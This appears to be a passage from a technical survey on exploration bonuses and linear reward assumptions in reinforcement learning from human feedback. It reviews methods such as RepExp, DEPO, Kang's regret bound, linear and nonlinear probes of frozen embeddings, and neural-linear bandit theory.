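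Tuyls and colleagues tested RepExp on mathematics problems, arithmetic puzzles and Python programming, with pools of 6,400 outputs per question, or 8,192 for problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They counted how many outputs a program had to check before finding a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, RepExp was over 50% more efficient than random selection on four of the five tasks. The gains were largest on hard questions.

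But the weakest models gained nothing or did worse. RepExp also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, perhaps because incoherent text also looks novel. RepExp reduces the number of checks, but the model still has to write the whole pool, so the method suits fields where checking is expensive. In a preliminary test on protein sequences, RepExp needed an average of 6.7 checks to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random selection, although these checks were computer predictions rather than laboratory tests.

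In a second set of experiments, Tuyls and colleagues added the squared width to the reward as a bonus during reinforcement learning. The baseline, GRPO, samples a group of outputs for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With eight outputs per group, they projected the hidden states to only 32 coordinates, or 128 for the AIME experiment. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus was as likely to produce a correct answer in 80 attempts as the GRPO model was in 256.

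Unlike LinUCB's bonus, this one does not depend on what the learner tested earlier. The algorithm rebuilds the design matrix for every group, so the bonus measures an output's novelty only relative to the others in that group. Tuyls and colleagues also withheld the bonus when every output in a group was wrong, because it hurt performance, though exploration should in principle matter most on such questions.

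These experiments show that distance between hidden states is a useful measure of how different two attempts are, at least in stronger models. They do not test whether human judgments are linear in the embedding, because a program checks each answer and RepExp never estimates θ.

### Data-dependent exploration from comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same pooled hidden states, again with 512 coordinates, to learn from comparisons. Its algorithm, DEPO, keeps a design matrix of embedding differences from all past comparisons and adds an exploration bonus to the DPO training loss. It samples outputs from the current model rather than searching for the one with the highest optimistic score.

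The experiments follow Chen and colleagues' set-up, with the same starting model and judge and three rounds of training. The table compares win rates against the starting model for DEPO, plain DPO, XPO and POPO, a method from their work on SE-POPO.

| Method | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Average reward | Win rate, general prompts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% ± 0.7 | −2.36 ± 0.13 | 91.2% ± 0.5 | −0.02 ± 0.19 |
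| XPO | 72.9% ± 0.6 | −2.11 ± 0.34 | 91.6% ± 0.4 | 0.64 ± 0.29 |
| POPO | 73.2% ± 0.5 | −2.02 ± 0.16 | 92.4% ± 0.7 | 0.60 ± 0.23 |
| DEPO | 74.1% ± 0.5 | −1.94 ± 0.28 | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 0.66 ± 0.21 |

DEPO scores best in every column, but most of its leads over POPO are smaller than the error ranges. The gains were larger in a programming test where the judge preferred whichever program passed more test cases. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 58.4% and 15.2% for XPO, the next best.

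The bonus itself probably does not explain these gains. For each past comparison, the loss contains a term σ(u + b), where u depends on the model in training and b is the bonus. Since b does not depend on that model, it affects training only by changing the slope of σ, by at most a factor of eᵇ. DEPO scales the bonus so that its median is about 0.02, which changes the slope by at most 2% for a typical comparison. The study tests three scales for the bonus, all nonzero.

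The evidence that DEPO tests more directions also has a problem, because two of the study's figures are inconsistent. The study reports that the ten leading directions hold 59% of the total squared length of DEPO's embedding differences, compared with 69% for DPO. It also reports an effective dimension equal to 81% of the 512 coordinates. But under the study's own formula, if ten directions hold 59% of the total, the effective dimension cannot exceed 29, or about 6% of the coordinates.

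The theory shows no clear advantage either. Under a diversity condition like Lee and colleagues', which requires all eigenvalues to be at least some m > 0, the exploration term in DEPO's regret bound is of order √(dT/m) instead of d√T. But m again cannot exceed 1/d, so √(dT/m) is at least d√T.

### Learning without a bonus

A simpler training loop has no bonus. In each round, the current model writes K outputs, a judge picks a favourite, and the learner refits its reward estimate r̂ to all the choices so far. The next model gives output y with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(η r̂(x, y)). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, proves that this loop's total regret can stay below a constant for any number of rounds T. Kang counts only the loss from the output that r̂ ranks first, whereas earlier work, which bounded the regret by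 a multiple of log T, also counted the loss from the model's random sampling.

The loop can do without a bonus because it keeps sampling outputs with lower predicted rewards. In the earlier two-feature example, the learner without a bonus kept choosing A, with predictions of 0.7 for A and 0.42 for the better output, B. If the base model produces the two equally often and η is 5, the loop still produces B 20% of the time and soon corrects the error. But if the base model produces B only once in a million samples, the loop produces it about once in 4 million.

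Kang's theorem mainly requires that the true reward belong to the set of reward functions the learner considers, and that this set be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of its members can approximate all the others. The best output must also beat every other output by at least a fixed gap, for almost every prompt. This requires a unique best output, so the best answer and all its near-copies would have to count as one output, even if, as Kang argues, developers can often ignore imperceptible differences in quality.

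The constant can also be enormous, because it grows as exp(4ηBK), where B is the largest absolute reward. With two outputs per comparison, B = 1 and η = 3, Kang's formula gives a value more than 10¹³ times the largest possible loss in one round, even with favourable values for the other quantities. Regret was much lower in Kang's simulation, where it fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. However, the simulation had only six actions and drew one of the two actions in each comparison uniformly at random, so the learner could try all six within a few dozen rounds.

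The exponential constant is consistent with the known limits of learning without a bonus. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that online DPO, which has no bonus, needs at least as many judgments on some problems as the smaller of C and exp(ηR_max). XPO's guarantee is of order d²/ε² judgments, regardless of coverage. Even with a large ε, the bonus therefore has a proven advantage only if C exceeds about d², which is 16.8 million for d = 4,096. C is far below that when the base model gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts. The small difference between DPO and DEPO in the table fits this analysis, since a bonus helps little when the base model already produces good outputs fairly often.

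Kang's result bounds the regret of the output that r̂ ranks highest among all the texts the base model could write, but a developer who deploys the model would still have to find that output.

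## How well linear functions of fixed embeddings predict human judgments

The guarantees of LinUCB and OFUL hold only if the judge's expected score is a linear function of the embedding. Most of the evidence on this comes from linear probes, which are linear predictors fitted to the hidden states of a frozen language model, and from reward models with only a small head trained on stored embeddings. These predictors do better than chance and sometimes match much larger models. But in the most direct test on human choices, a small nonlinear network did better than a linear predictor on the same embeddings, and reward models trained end to end often do better than either, given enough data.

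### What a test has to compare

A researcher can test the linear reward assumption by fitting a linear and a nonlinear predictor to the same frozen embeddings. If the nonlinear predictor is better at predicting new judgments, the embeddings contain information about the judge that the linear predictor misses. A researcher can also compare these predictors with a fine-tuned reward model, whose whole network changes during training. If the fine-tuned model does better, the frozen embeddings either lack some of the relevant information or hold it in a form that the small predictors cannot extract. Equal performance is weaker evidence, because the more flexible model may have had too few judgments to learn from.

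Most studies measure success by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the predictor gives the higher score to the reply a person preferred. This figure mixes the predictor's errors with disagreement among raters. Suppose that a rater picks the better of two replies with probability a, independently of the predictor's mistakes. A predictor that orders a share q of the pairs correctly then has an accuracy of

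aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

If a is 0.75, a perfect predictor scores only 75%, and one that orders 80% of the pairs correctly scores 65%. Disagreement also shrinks the differences between predictors. Here, a 10-point gap in correctly ordered pairs becomes a 5-point gap in accuracy.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the misspecification level ε, which is the largest gap, over all prompts and outputs, between the true expected reward and the best linear function of the embedding. Theorists use ε to calculate how much regret a wrong linear model can cause. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when ε is above zero. For example, suppose the embedding consists of a constant and one number s between 0 and 1, and the expected reward is s². Ranking outputs by s puts every pair in the right order, but any linear function of s differs from s² by at least 0.125 for some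 value of s.

Accuracy is an average over the pairs in a dataset. If the predictor badly overrates a kind of output that makes up one in 1,000, only about one pair in 500 contains such an output, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. A learner that searches for high predicted scores could choose such outputs far more often than they appear in the dataset.

### Kirin's test on a frozen model

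*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of linear and nonlinear predictors of human choices. The figures here are from the third version, dated November 2026. Kirin used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, and averaged the hidden states from the last pass over the tokens of a conversation to get an embedding with 2,048 coordinates. The judgments come from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two final replies to the same conversation.

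Kirin fitted a logistic regression to the difference between the two embeddings in each of 32,000 pairs and tested it on 8,000 other pairs. This probe is the linear Bradley–Terry model. The nonlinear predictors are small networks that take as input the same embeddings projected onto their 512 leading principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

| Predictor | Input | Accuracy |
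|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer reply | length | 51.8% |
| Linear probe | 2,048 coordinates | 61.5% |
| Linear probe | 512 components | 62.5% |
| Network that scores each reply separately | 512 components | 64.9% |
| Network that reads both replies together | 512 components | 65.6% |

The network that scores each reply separately beats the original linear probe by 3.3 points, but about one point of this comes from the change of input. When both use the same 512 components, the network leads by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1). The embedding therefore contains some information about people's choices that the linear probe does not capture.

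The one-point gain from the change of input shows that the original probe did not find the best linear function of the 2,048 coordinates, since any linear function of the 512 components is also a linear function of those coordinates. Some of the probe's error must come from fitting 2,048 weights to limited data, and more judgments would reduce that error. The result also supports projecting embeddings to fewer dimensions, because going from 2,048 to 512 coordinates divides d² by 16 and did not reduce accuracy in this test.

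How wrong the linear model is depends on how noisy the labels are. Kirin notes that HH-RLHF labels are noisy but does not estimate the amount of noise. The formula above gives the following shares for three possible values of a.

| Chance that a rater picks the better reply | Pairs ordered correctly by the linear probe (512 components) | Pairs ordered correctly by the per-reply network |
|---|---|---|
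| 100% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| 75% | 75.0% | 79.8% |
| 65% | 91.7% | 99.7% |

Judging the network and the linear probe by their accuracy requires knowing how often raters pick the better reply. If they pick it only 65% of the time, the network is almost perfect and the probe is good, but if they always pick it, both are poor. Repeated judgments of the same pairs would help, because they would show how often raters agree.

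Kirin also tested whether preferences can be expressed as a separate score for each reply, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. A linear probe on differences cannot test this, because for any weights w, w·(φ₁ − φ₂) is one reply's score minus the other's. A network that reads both replies together could represent cyclic preferences. It beat a network that scores each reply separately by 0.7 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.4, which Kirin counts as unresolved under a rule fixed before fitting either network. In two secondary analyses, the differences were −0.3 and 0.0 points. These results give little sign that reading the replies together helps, but the settings selected for both networks in the main analysis were the smallest width and strongest penalty tried, so other settings might do better.

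### Three controls and two withdrawn results

The first version of Kirin's paper reported much higher figures of 95.2% for a nonlinear evaluator that read both replies and 84.5% for a linear probe. Kirin has withdrawn both figures, which resulted from errors that are easy to make in any study of paired comparisons.

The 95.2% came from position bias. Kirin had shuffled the order of the replies during training, but the preferred reply came first in every test pair. When Kirin reran the test, the evaluator scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% in the reverse order. In 75.8% of the pairs, it favoured the first reply in both orders. Its score was a part that depended on the replies plus an offset that favoured the first position. Averaging over the two orders cancels the offset and gives an accuracy of 64.7% on the 8,552 pairs of the dataset's test split.

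An earlier check could not have detected the offset. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

The 84.5% came from leakage between the training and test data. For every pair, Kirin had created two rows, the embedding difference z with the label 1 and its mirror image −z with the label 0, and then split the rows at random. Many test rows were therefore mirror images of training rows. A linear probe without a constant term gives −z the opposite score to z, so it classifies a test row correctly whenever it has memorized the mirror image.

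The same kind of split had the opposite effect on a probe that labelled single replies as chosen or rejected. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply from the same pair was in the training data. The two replies shared a conversation but had opposite labels, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label. It was right only 21.75% of the time, well below chance, and Kirin's first version took this as evidence that the model represents preferences only as comparisons. Keeping all rows from one pair on the same side of the split fixes the problem. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also trains its probes on mirrored differences, which must be split by pair.

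The remaining control is for truncation, which made the linear probe look worse than it was. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair differ only at the end. Kirin's second version kept the first 384 tokens of each conversation, which removed the differing text from 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs. Another 34 pairs were already identical. The embedding difference was zero for all 649 pairs, and the scoring rule counted these ties as errors. The reported accuracy was therefore 56.5%, compared with 61.5% on the pairs whose inputs differed. The third version keeps the last 384 tokens and gives half credit for ties.

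Even with these controls, the study has a narrow base. It has a single author and covers one dataset and one small, unusual family of models. It tests only the state at the end of each pass through the layers, averaged over tokens, so a linear predictor might do better with a different layer or another way of pooling. It also used up to 32,000 existing judgments on pairs of ordinary replies. A bandit algorithm would try outputs in untested directions, where a linear fit to ordinary replies may be less accurate.

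Other work also favours nonlinear heads or extra features. In *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, a one-layer linear head performed worst of the designs compared and a two-layer head performed best. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) puts a nonlinear network on the last-layer embedding of Google's Gemini Nano, even though a linear head would have made it easier to compute uncertainty for exploration.

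*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds four features to text embeddings: the length of the response, signs of refusal, a toxicity score and the similarity between prompt and response. Together they improve predictions much more than any one of them alone. A linear bandit could easily include such features, since each adds only one coordinate to φ. They would help most when a linear function of the original embedding cannot express them, as with the similarity between a prompt and a response that are embedded separately.

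### Frozen features and fine-tuned reward models

Full fine-tuning also leaves most of the error. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) trained every parameter of three small language models on preference data. With standard training, accuracy on the rm-static dataset rose from 60.5% for a model with 70 million parameters to 68.4% for one with 3 billion. On SHP, it rose from 60.8% to 66.5%. The data differ from Kirin's, but the accuracies are in a similar range, so an accuracy between 60% and 70% does not by itself show that freezing the embedding caused the errors.

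A linear model on frozen features can even outperform a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuned model is weak. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports 66% for a linear reward model on Anthropic's data, against 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is a weak baseline. The linear model also scored 4.5 points higher than Kirin's original probe did on data from the same source. Differences in test pairs and training may account for some of that gap, but the choice of embedding could matter as much as whether the head is linear or nonlinear.

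*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) uses 8,000 preference pairs to compare training only the classification head with fine-tuning the whole network.

| Test data | Frozen network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 62.2% | 66.1% |
| HHH Alignment | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| MT Bench | 67.6% | 67.7% |

Fine-tuning gained about four points on familiar data but lost nearly as much on HHH Alignment, a different set of comparisons. According to the study, this loss occurs because fine-tuning on a small dataset distorts useful features from pre-training, but with enough data the fine-tuned model can overtake the frozen one on unfamiliar data as well.

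The amount and quality of the data also mattered in *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained two kinds of nonlinear predictor on stored 2,048-coordinate embeddings from Gemma 2B, a small Google model: a three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 parameters and an ensemble of decision trees. It compared these with reward models made by fine-tuning GPT-2 or Gemma 2B itself. The number of training comparisons ranged from 500 to 10,000, and the error rate in the labels from about 5% to about 45%.

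The predictors on stored embeddings always beat the fine-tuned GPT-2, and they matched or beat the fine-tuned Gemma 2B when labels were few or very noisy. On prompts about harmlessness they matched Gemma throughout, but on prompts about helpfulness they fell behind it as the labels became more numerous and more accurate. One would expect this pattern if the frozen embedding lacks some information about helpfulness. The missing information hardly matters when there is little data, because the errors from noise are so large, but it limits accuracy as more data shrinks those errors.

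Training on stored embeddings also takes far less compute. On 10,000 samples, the decision trees trained in 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Gemma 2B took 4,755 seconds on a graphics card, even with a method that updates only a small set of added weights. However, because Sun and colleagues took their labels from an existing reward model rather than from people, their results show how well one kind of model can imitate another. They also did not report results for a linear predictor, so the experiments provide more evidence about frozen embeddings than about linearity.

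Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, separate the quality of the features from the quality of the head. They took the base model Qwen3.8-27B and a version that their company, FuturixAI, had adapted to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities, and trained new heads on the hidden states of both models with the same labels (1,600 for two benchmarks and 400 for the other two). They compared the results by Brier score, an average of squared differences between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, where lower is better. Unlike accuracy, the Brier score takes into account how confident a prediction is.

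| Benchmark | New head, base features | New head, adapted features | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 0.198 | 0.177 | 0.210 |
| JudgeBench | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.372 |
| RM-Bench | 0.186 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.153 |

The adapted features do better on three of the four benchmarks, and the two sets of features tie on RewardBench 2. Since both models received new heads, the difference comes from the features. The new head raised the base model's PPE score from 0.217 but closed only about half of the gap. The last column shows a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that its developers trained on 26 million preference pairs. It is far ahead on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which test preference comparisons, but behind on PPE, which tests whether a single answer is correct. Features that work well for one kind of judgment may therefore work poorly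 for another.

Agnihotri and Kapoor were testing their own company's model, so these results are not fully independent. They focused mainly on correctness, which a program can often check, rather than human preference. They also do not say that the new heads were linear, so their comparison is evidence only about the features.

Research on images and text has found a larger gap between frozen and fine-tuned features. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) put a linear head on a frozen Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. They mostly trained the head without preference labels, to score a real caption above a copy with an error, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. On this task the frozen model did as well as a fully fine-tuned one. But when they trained on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of AI feedback, fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy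 on a reward benchmark by 11 points, to 61.3%.

The same experiments suggest that an earlier layer is a better source of φ than the last layer, which is usually used. This held for every size of Qwen3-VL that Li and colleagues tested. In the 4-billion-parameter version, reading the state six layers below the top instead of at the last layer added 5.8 points. That is more than twice the gain Kirin found from replacing a linear predictor with a network, although the tasks are different.

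### Probes for particular qualities and for correctness

An overall preference may combine several qualities, some of which may be easier to predict with a linear function than others. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear classifiers to frozen last-token states for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With two labels per quality, the average accuracy was 75.2% for the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 79.6% for a reward model built on it. In a harder version with three labels, the averages in their table are 62.0% and 67.0%, although their text gives 64.5% for the reward model.

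The averages probably overstate how much the classifiers learned. Five reward models from different developers all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which would happen if their classifiers always chose the more common label. If so, the chat model's 89.1% is worse than always choosing that label. Harmlessness gives clearer evidence because accuracies on it vary widely. The chat model scored 80.4%, the reward model 90.9%, and one other reward model only 54.5%. Huo and colleagues describe their baselines in one place as models trained on preference data, so the 75.2% may not come from an unmodified chat model.

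Linear predictors have done well at recognising correct reasoning. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a linear classifier predicted from a language model's hidden states whether its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The embedding was the average hidden state over all tokens, reduced to 50 dimensions. Accuracy was about 80% at every layer, compared with about 50% for a constant guess, since the model solves roughly half of these problems at the first attempt.

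The 80% figure does not show that correctness is closer to linear than human preference is. A solution's correctness is determined by a reference answer, so disagreement among raters does not limit the accuracy a classifier can reach. The figure also covers solutions to different problems, so a classifier could do fairly well by recognising hard problems, which would not help a learner choose between two answers to the same prompt.

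Guo and colleagues' full method, SWIFT, does have to choose between such answers. It computes a reward and a weight for each token, both from linear functions of the hidden states in all layers, and scores the solution by the weighted average of the token rewards. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote 64 solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset and SWIFT picked one, 62.6% of the picks were correct, compared with 47.2% for a single attempt. The best of six much larger reward models reached 53.4%, but SWIFT had the advantage of being trained on 6,000 problems from the same dataset. SWIFT also doesn't satisfy the linear reward assumption exactly, because the token weights depend on the hidden states through a logistic function learned from the labels. The score is therefore not a linear function of one fixed embedding.

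### Linear models in the psychology of judgment

Psychologists had found earlier that simple weighted sums can reproduce complicated human judgments. In *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg fitted linear models to the judgments of 29 clinicians, who had rated 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic from 11 scores on a personality test. The models reproduced the judgments well, and most predicted the actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, because a model applies its weights consistently. In *Linear Models in Decision Making* (1974), Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained why linear models can fit well even when the underlying process is not linear. When raising a cue always moves the judgment in the same direction, a weighted sum comes close to many other ways of combining the cues, and noise obscures much of the remaining difference. If a judge multiplies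 two independent cues, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear fit has a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's scores. But when both cues are 1, it predicts 0.75 instead of the true score of 1, and no linear function has a maximum error below 0.25. A linear model can therefore fit well on average and still have a large ε. The error in this example is largest when each cue is at 0 or 1, which includes the output with the highest score. The argument applies only partly to language models, since raising a coordinate of an embedding, unlike raising a clinician's cue, need not consistently make the judgment better or worse.

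### Ranking accuracy and picking the best output

Ranking accuracy gives equal weight to every pair of outputs, but a bandit algorithm has to find a good output. Suppose a language model writes 16 candidates, which form 120 pairs, and the candidate ranked first is selected. A predictor that ranks the worst candidate first and the other 15 in the correct order gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%. If it instead ranks the best candidate first and the others at random, its expected accuracy is 56%.

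The vision-language experiments of Li and colleagues contain milder cases of the same problem. They used their linear heads for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N outputs and the reward model picks one. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the head on a 2-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 66.9%, and the head on an 8-billion-parameter model had 68.2%. But on a set of hard questions about images, the smaller model's head picked correct answers more often, by 3.6 points.

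They then trained a head on the language model's own outputs, which automatic checks had labeled as successes or failures. Its accuracy on the benchmark was lower, at 61.5%. But when it selected among 16 captions for an image, captions that mentioned absent objects were 5.1 points less frequent than in the model's default output. The earlier heads had brought no such improvement. The check for absent objects both supplied some of the training labels and measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

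Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the comparisons used in training. Benchmark pairs contain other models' mistakes, while best-of-N selection requires telling one model's successes from its failures. Two of their heads, trained on different subsets of the altered captions, had nearly the same accuracy on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether a response described things not in the image.

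A reward model's accuracy can still correlate with the results of the language model trained on it. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train a language model. For every quality they tested, the correlation between the reward model's probing accuracy and the language model's win rate was above 0.8. But the ten reward models differed only in which of two base models they used and in the amount of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data from one source can improve a reward model on every measure. Accuracy is a less reliable guide to the language model's results when the reward models have learned from different kinds of comparison, as they had in Li and colleagues' experiments.

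## What changes when the embedding is learned from the judgments

In many reward models, training adjusts the whole network, so each batch of judgments changes both the embedding and the weights of the linear head. The guarantees of LinUCB and OFUL require an embedding that is fixed before the judgments arrive, so they do not cover these models.

### Linear by construction

The output of a fine-tuned reward model with a linear head is linear in the model's last hidden state, whatever the judges' preferences. In an earlier example, the embedding consisted of a constant and a number s, and the expected judgment was s². No linear function of that embedding fits the judgments exactly. But if training can change the network, one coordinate of the last layer can become s², and a linear head then fits them exactly. In the extreme case, the network computes its entire prediction in one coordinate,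 and the head outputs that coordinate unchanged.

The linear form of a fine-tuned model is therefore not evidence that human judgments are linear in a space fixed beforehand. Even a good fit shows only that the network is flexible enough to fit the judgments.

### Why the OFUL guarantee needs a fixed embedding

OFUL's proof bounds a sum over past outputs, where each term is the output's embedding multiplied by the noise in its score. The noise must have mean zero given that embedding. Retraining breaks this condition because the network then embeds past outputs using weights that depend on the noise in their scores.

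Suppose the scores of 100 outputs are pure noise with standard deviation 1, so the true weight of any feature is zero. The learner picks one feature from a million candidates, each of them +1 or −1 at random for every output. If it picks before seeing the scores, OFUL's interval (with λ, S and R all 1 and δ = 0.05) extends 0.42 on either side of the estimate and contains zero at least 95% of the time. If it instead picks the feature that fits the scores best, the estimated weight is typically about 0.47 in size, so the interval usually excludes zero. A learner that trains a network with billions of weights has far more freedom to fit noise than one that picks from a million features.

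Retraining also makes the design matrix out of date. Let λ = 1, and suppose judges scored output A 99 times while its embedding was (1, 0), so V = diag(100, 1). Retraining then moves A to (0.6, 0.8) and B, an output nobody has scored, to (1, 0).

| Output | Judgments | New embedding | Width from old V | Width from rebuilt V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.80 |

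With the old matrix, the algorithm gives a large exploration bonus to the well-tested output and almost none to the untested one. To correct this, the learner has to embed every past output again and rebuild V, so it can no longer discard the texts and keep only V and b. For 10,000 outputs of 500 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters, each rebuild takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations. Li and colleagues also use running totals in their one-pass reward modeling, and they name the fixed φ as a limitation.

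Even a rebuilt V measures only the uncertainty about the head's weights. Suppose the judges have never compared answers that differ in whether they cite sources, and the network gives the same embedding to an answer with citations and one without. Every θ in the confidence ellipsoid then gives the two answers the same value, so the width of their difference is zero. The algorithm treats them as certainly equal in value, and no exploration bonus will lead it to compare them.

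A developer can satisfy the proof's condition on the noise by training the network on a first batch of judgments, freezing it, and starting again with an empty V, so that the embedding is fixed before the later judgments arrive. The first batch then no longer counts as evidence about θ, and the expected judgment must still be linear in the frozen embedding.

### Neural-linear bandits

Neural-linear bandits alternate between training a network on past rewards and exploring with a linear method that treats the network's last hidden layer as a fixed embedding. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) compared this approach with many other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty. Their version used Thompson sampling with a Bayesian linear regression on the last layer, and it performed well on several datasets. After each training phase, they recomputed the features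 for the entire stored dataset. When they limited the storage, performance fell considerably because the algorithm lost what it had learned from the discarded data.

In *Neural Linear Bandits*, Zahavy and Mannor (2019) proposed likelihood matching, a method for a learner that can store only a limited number of past examples. Before training, the learner records the width of each stored example in the old embedding. After training, it looks for a new design matrix that gives the same examples the same widths in the new embedding. This carries the uncertainty from discarded examples over to the new features. The learner uses the weights of the network's retrained last layer as its starting estimate of θ.

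In the example above, the new matrix would have to give A a width of 0.10 at its new position. This requirement does not determine the width of B, because a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has three free entries and A supplies only one equation. With 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 8.4 million free entries, so 10,000 stored outputs would leave most of them undetermined.

Likelihood matching also relies on a much stronger version of the linear reward assumption, in which the expected reward is exactly linear in every embedding the network passes through during training. Zahavy and Mannor concede that this may be unrealistic. They also point out that the existing regret proof for linear Thompson sampling does not cover the Bayesian regression they adopted from the 2018 study. That regression estimates the noise level as well as θ, which makes very large random draws of θ more likely than the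 proof allows.

In their tests, likelihood matching helped when memory was limited. One test was sentiment analysis of text, where each input had about 8,000 numbers, too many for a linear method to use directly. *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) presents a later version that updates fully online and performed about as well as the method with unlimited memory.

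### Neural-LinUCB and the price of a guarantee

*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) gave the first regret bound for a neural-linear method. Its algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, applies LinUCB's rule to the last layer and retrains the network at regular intervals. Each past output enters the design matrix V with the embedding it had when the learner chose it, and the algorithm does not rebuild V after retraining.

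Learning the embedding from the judgments satisfies the proof's condition on the noise, although it may seem to introduce the error in the table above. The network's weights in any round depend only on earlier scores, so the embedding is fixed before the judge scores the output. However, V now combines embeddings from different versions of the network, and a single θ may not fit them all. The confidence bound therefore has an additional bias term for the error in the embedding, and the exploration bonus does not include this term.

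The regret bound has two parts. One is of order d√T, as for OFUL. The other is of order

T · m^(−1/6) · ‖r − r̃‖,

multiplied by d^(5/2) and further factors. Here m is the number of units in each hidden layer, and ‖r − r̃‖ is a weighted measure of how far the network's predictions are from the true rewards on all the candidates that appear. If that measure stays bounded, the second part grows only as √T when m is at least T³. For 10,000 rounds, this means a trillion units per layer. For d = 4,096, the factor d^(5/2) is another billion.

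The theorem also requires training steps whose size shrinks in proportion to 1/T^5.5. With steps this small, the hidden layers' weights stay within a distance of 1/(T√m) of their random starting values. This limits how far the embedding can drift, but it also means the network learns almost nothing.

The experiments did not meet these conditions. With T = 15,000 rounds, Xu and colleagues used 2,000 units per layer, whereas T³ is about 3.4 trillion, and a step size of 10⁻⁵, whereas 1/T^5.5 alone is about 10⁻²³. Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than ordinary LinUCB on three classification datasets with 9 to 54 input features, so the learned embedding did help. But the theorem does not explain the improvement, because the network was much narrower and its step size much larger than the theorem assumes.

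### NeuralUCB: uncertainty about every weight

An exploration bonus based on the last layer alone misses uncertainty about the rest of the network. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) introduces NeuralUCB, an algorithm whose bonus covers all the weights. For each output, NeuralUCB computes the gradient of the predicted reward, a vector that records how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. It uses this gradient in place of φ in the bonus. For small changes in the weights, the prediction is approximately linear in them, with the gradient as the embedding.

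The gradient has one coordinate for every weight, so the design matrix for a model with 8 billion parameters would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Because the full matrix is so large, the algorithm keeps only its diagonal in experiments. Xu and colleagues compared this simplified version with Neural-LinUCB on the same three datasets. The simplified version had higher regret and took longer, 19,028 seconds against 783 on one dataset. The researchers suggest that the diagonal approximation makes the bonus inaccurate.

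NeuralUCB's regret bound is of order d̃√T, where the effective dimension is

d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

H is the neural tangent kernel matrix, which holds the inner products of the gradients of a very wide, untrained network. It has one row for each of the K candidates in each of the T rounds. If these gradients vary mainly in a few directions, d̃ can be far smaller than the number of weights. The theorem requires almost nothing of the reward function except that it be bounded, because a wide enough network has more weights than there are candidates, so some weighted sum of its initial gradients reproduces any list of TK rewards exactly. More complex rewards require a coefficient vector with a larger norm, which multiplies part of the bound.

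One step of the proof requires a width of order T⁴K⁴/λ₀⁴ units per layer, where λ₀ > 0 is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of H. For T = 10,000 rounds with K = 16 candidates each, T⁴K⁴ is about 6.6 × 10²⁰.

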